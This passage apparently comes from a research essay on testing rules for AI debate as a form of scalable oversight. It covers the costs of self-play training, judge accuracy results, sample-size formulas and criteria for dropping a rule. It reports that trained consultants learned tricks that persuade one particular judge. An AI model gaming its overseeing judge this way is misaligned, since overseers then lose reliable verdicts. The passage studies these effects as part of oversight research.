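Testing can also be expensive. With rebuttals, each question took about 52,500 calls to the debater and cost about $500, for a total of $14,000 across 28 questions. The 2026 training run in which critics learned to agree and then attack used a much smaller model and cost roughly $250 for 100 steps.

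### Training debaters through self-play

Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to win and measured the effect on the judge. Their debater was an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and it argued about the same kind of short-story questions that Michael and colleagues used. The model first learned from transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates. It then debated copies of itself, writing two versions of each speech, and training made it more likely to produce the version that left the judge more confident in its side. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had calibrated by training it on human verdicts.

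On 433 test questions, the fully trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the model before self-play. Judge accuracy was four percentage points higher with the fully trained debaters, with no such gain for consultants. The table gives averages over all versions of the models.

| Method | What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Both sides, with replies | 77% |
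| Double consultancy | Both sides together, without replies | 75% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |

Most of the gap in judges' accuracy between debate and single consultancy comes from hearing both sides. The replies seem to add little, since judges were equally accurate when each debater spoke only once. A rule about rebuttals would have had little to improve in this setting.

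After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. The win rates that the two judges gave the different versions had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned to persuade one judge in particular. I'd include this check in any test of a rule, because it needs no new training and can reveal tricks that work on only one judge.

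The experiment covered one small model and one kind of question, and the judge's main disadvantage was not having read the story. It also compared debate with consultancy rather than one debate rule with another. But the method is well suited to testing rules, because researchers can train debaters under each version of a rule and see whether the judge's accuracy rises or falls as the debaters get better at winning.

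The designer also needs to know when the debaters have trained for long enough. A steady win rate in self-play doesn't prove this, because both sides may be improving at the same speed. Kenton and colleagues instead matched each version of a player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Against the same opponent, later proposers did better until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics until about 25%. Comparing rules before such gains stop would favour whichever rule takes longer to exploit.

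### How many debates a test needs

Suppose judge accuracy is 75% without a rule and the designer hopes that the rule raises it to 80%. A test at the 5% level will wrongly report a difference one time in 20 when there is none. With 80% power, it will detect a true five-point rise four times out of five. If every debate is independent, the number needed for each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

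where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen level and power. The bracket is 0.1875 + 0.16 = 0.3475, and dividing by 0.05² gives 139. Multiplying by 7.84 gives about 1,090 debates with the rule and as many without it.

Several debates on one question are not independent, because an easy question tends to produce the right verdict every time. If each question gets *m* debates and results on the same question have correlation *ρ*, the designer has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten debates per question and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7. At that correlation, 28 questions provide no more information than about 93 independent debates, however often the models debate them.

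Published results can look more certain than they are when repeated attempts at the same question are treated as independent. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had a higher peak accuracy than training without a critic at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident for that reason. Arnesen and colleagues report a chance of less than one in a million that their four-point gain was luck. Four points on 433 questions is about 17 verdicts. Even if 17 verdicts improved and none got worse, the figure would be about one in 65,000. Their calculation must therefore use more than one verdict per question, or some finer measure, and its reliability depends on how it handles the repeats.

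Testing several rules at once raises the number further. If five useless rules are each tested at the 5% level, there is about a 23% chance that at least one appears to work. The simplest correction is to test each at the 1% level, which replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.58.

| Design | One rule | Each of five rules |
|---|---|---|
| Independent debates | 1,090 | 1,620 |
| Ten debates per question, correlation 0.3 | 4,000 on 400 questions | 6,000 on 600 questions |
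| One debate per question, same questions with and without the rule | 470 | 700 |

The figures are debates per version. The last row shows how using the same questions for both versions reduces the number of debates needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. It assumes that the rule changes the verdict from wrong to right on 10% of questions and from right to wrong on 5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* paired its questions this way, and with nearly 1,000 programming problems it could reliably detect differences of about three to five points.

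More debates can't make up for too few training runs. Ten thousand debates between models from a single run provide a lot of evidence about those models but little about how the rule affects training in general. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, detecting a five-point gain takes about four runs per version, and detecting a two-point gain takes about 17. Kenton and colleagues had three runs without a critic and four with one.

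### When to drop a rule

Before running the test, the designer should decide how large a gain would make the rule worth adding. If 1,090 debates per version show no difference, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.6 to +3.6 percentage points. That is enough to drop a rule that would have to add five points to be worthwhile, but if two points would be enough, the designer needs a larger test.

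Results with trained debaters should override results with untrained ones. Suppose a ban on late arguments raises judge accuracy from 75% to 80% with untrained debaters, but after training, accuracy is 72% with the ban and 74% without it. If the difference is consistent across training runs, and the proposals are no more accurate with the ban, the designer should drop it from training. The ban could still be useful for settling single questions with models that have never trained under it.

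Researchers should also drop a rule if debate with it does no better than a single critique using the same number of tokens, or if its gains disappear when the judge changes. Wrong acceptances should count extra in training.

A rule is hardest to assess when proposals improve under it but the judge gets worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that how fast the judge gets worse matters more than how good it was at the start. If the decline levels off and the proposals remain accurate, the rule can be kept. If the judge is still getting worse when training ends, I would drop the rule even if the proposals look good, because real tasks have no answer key to show when the proposals stop improving.
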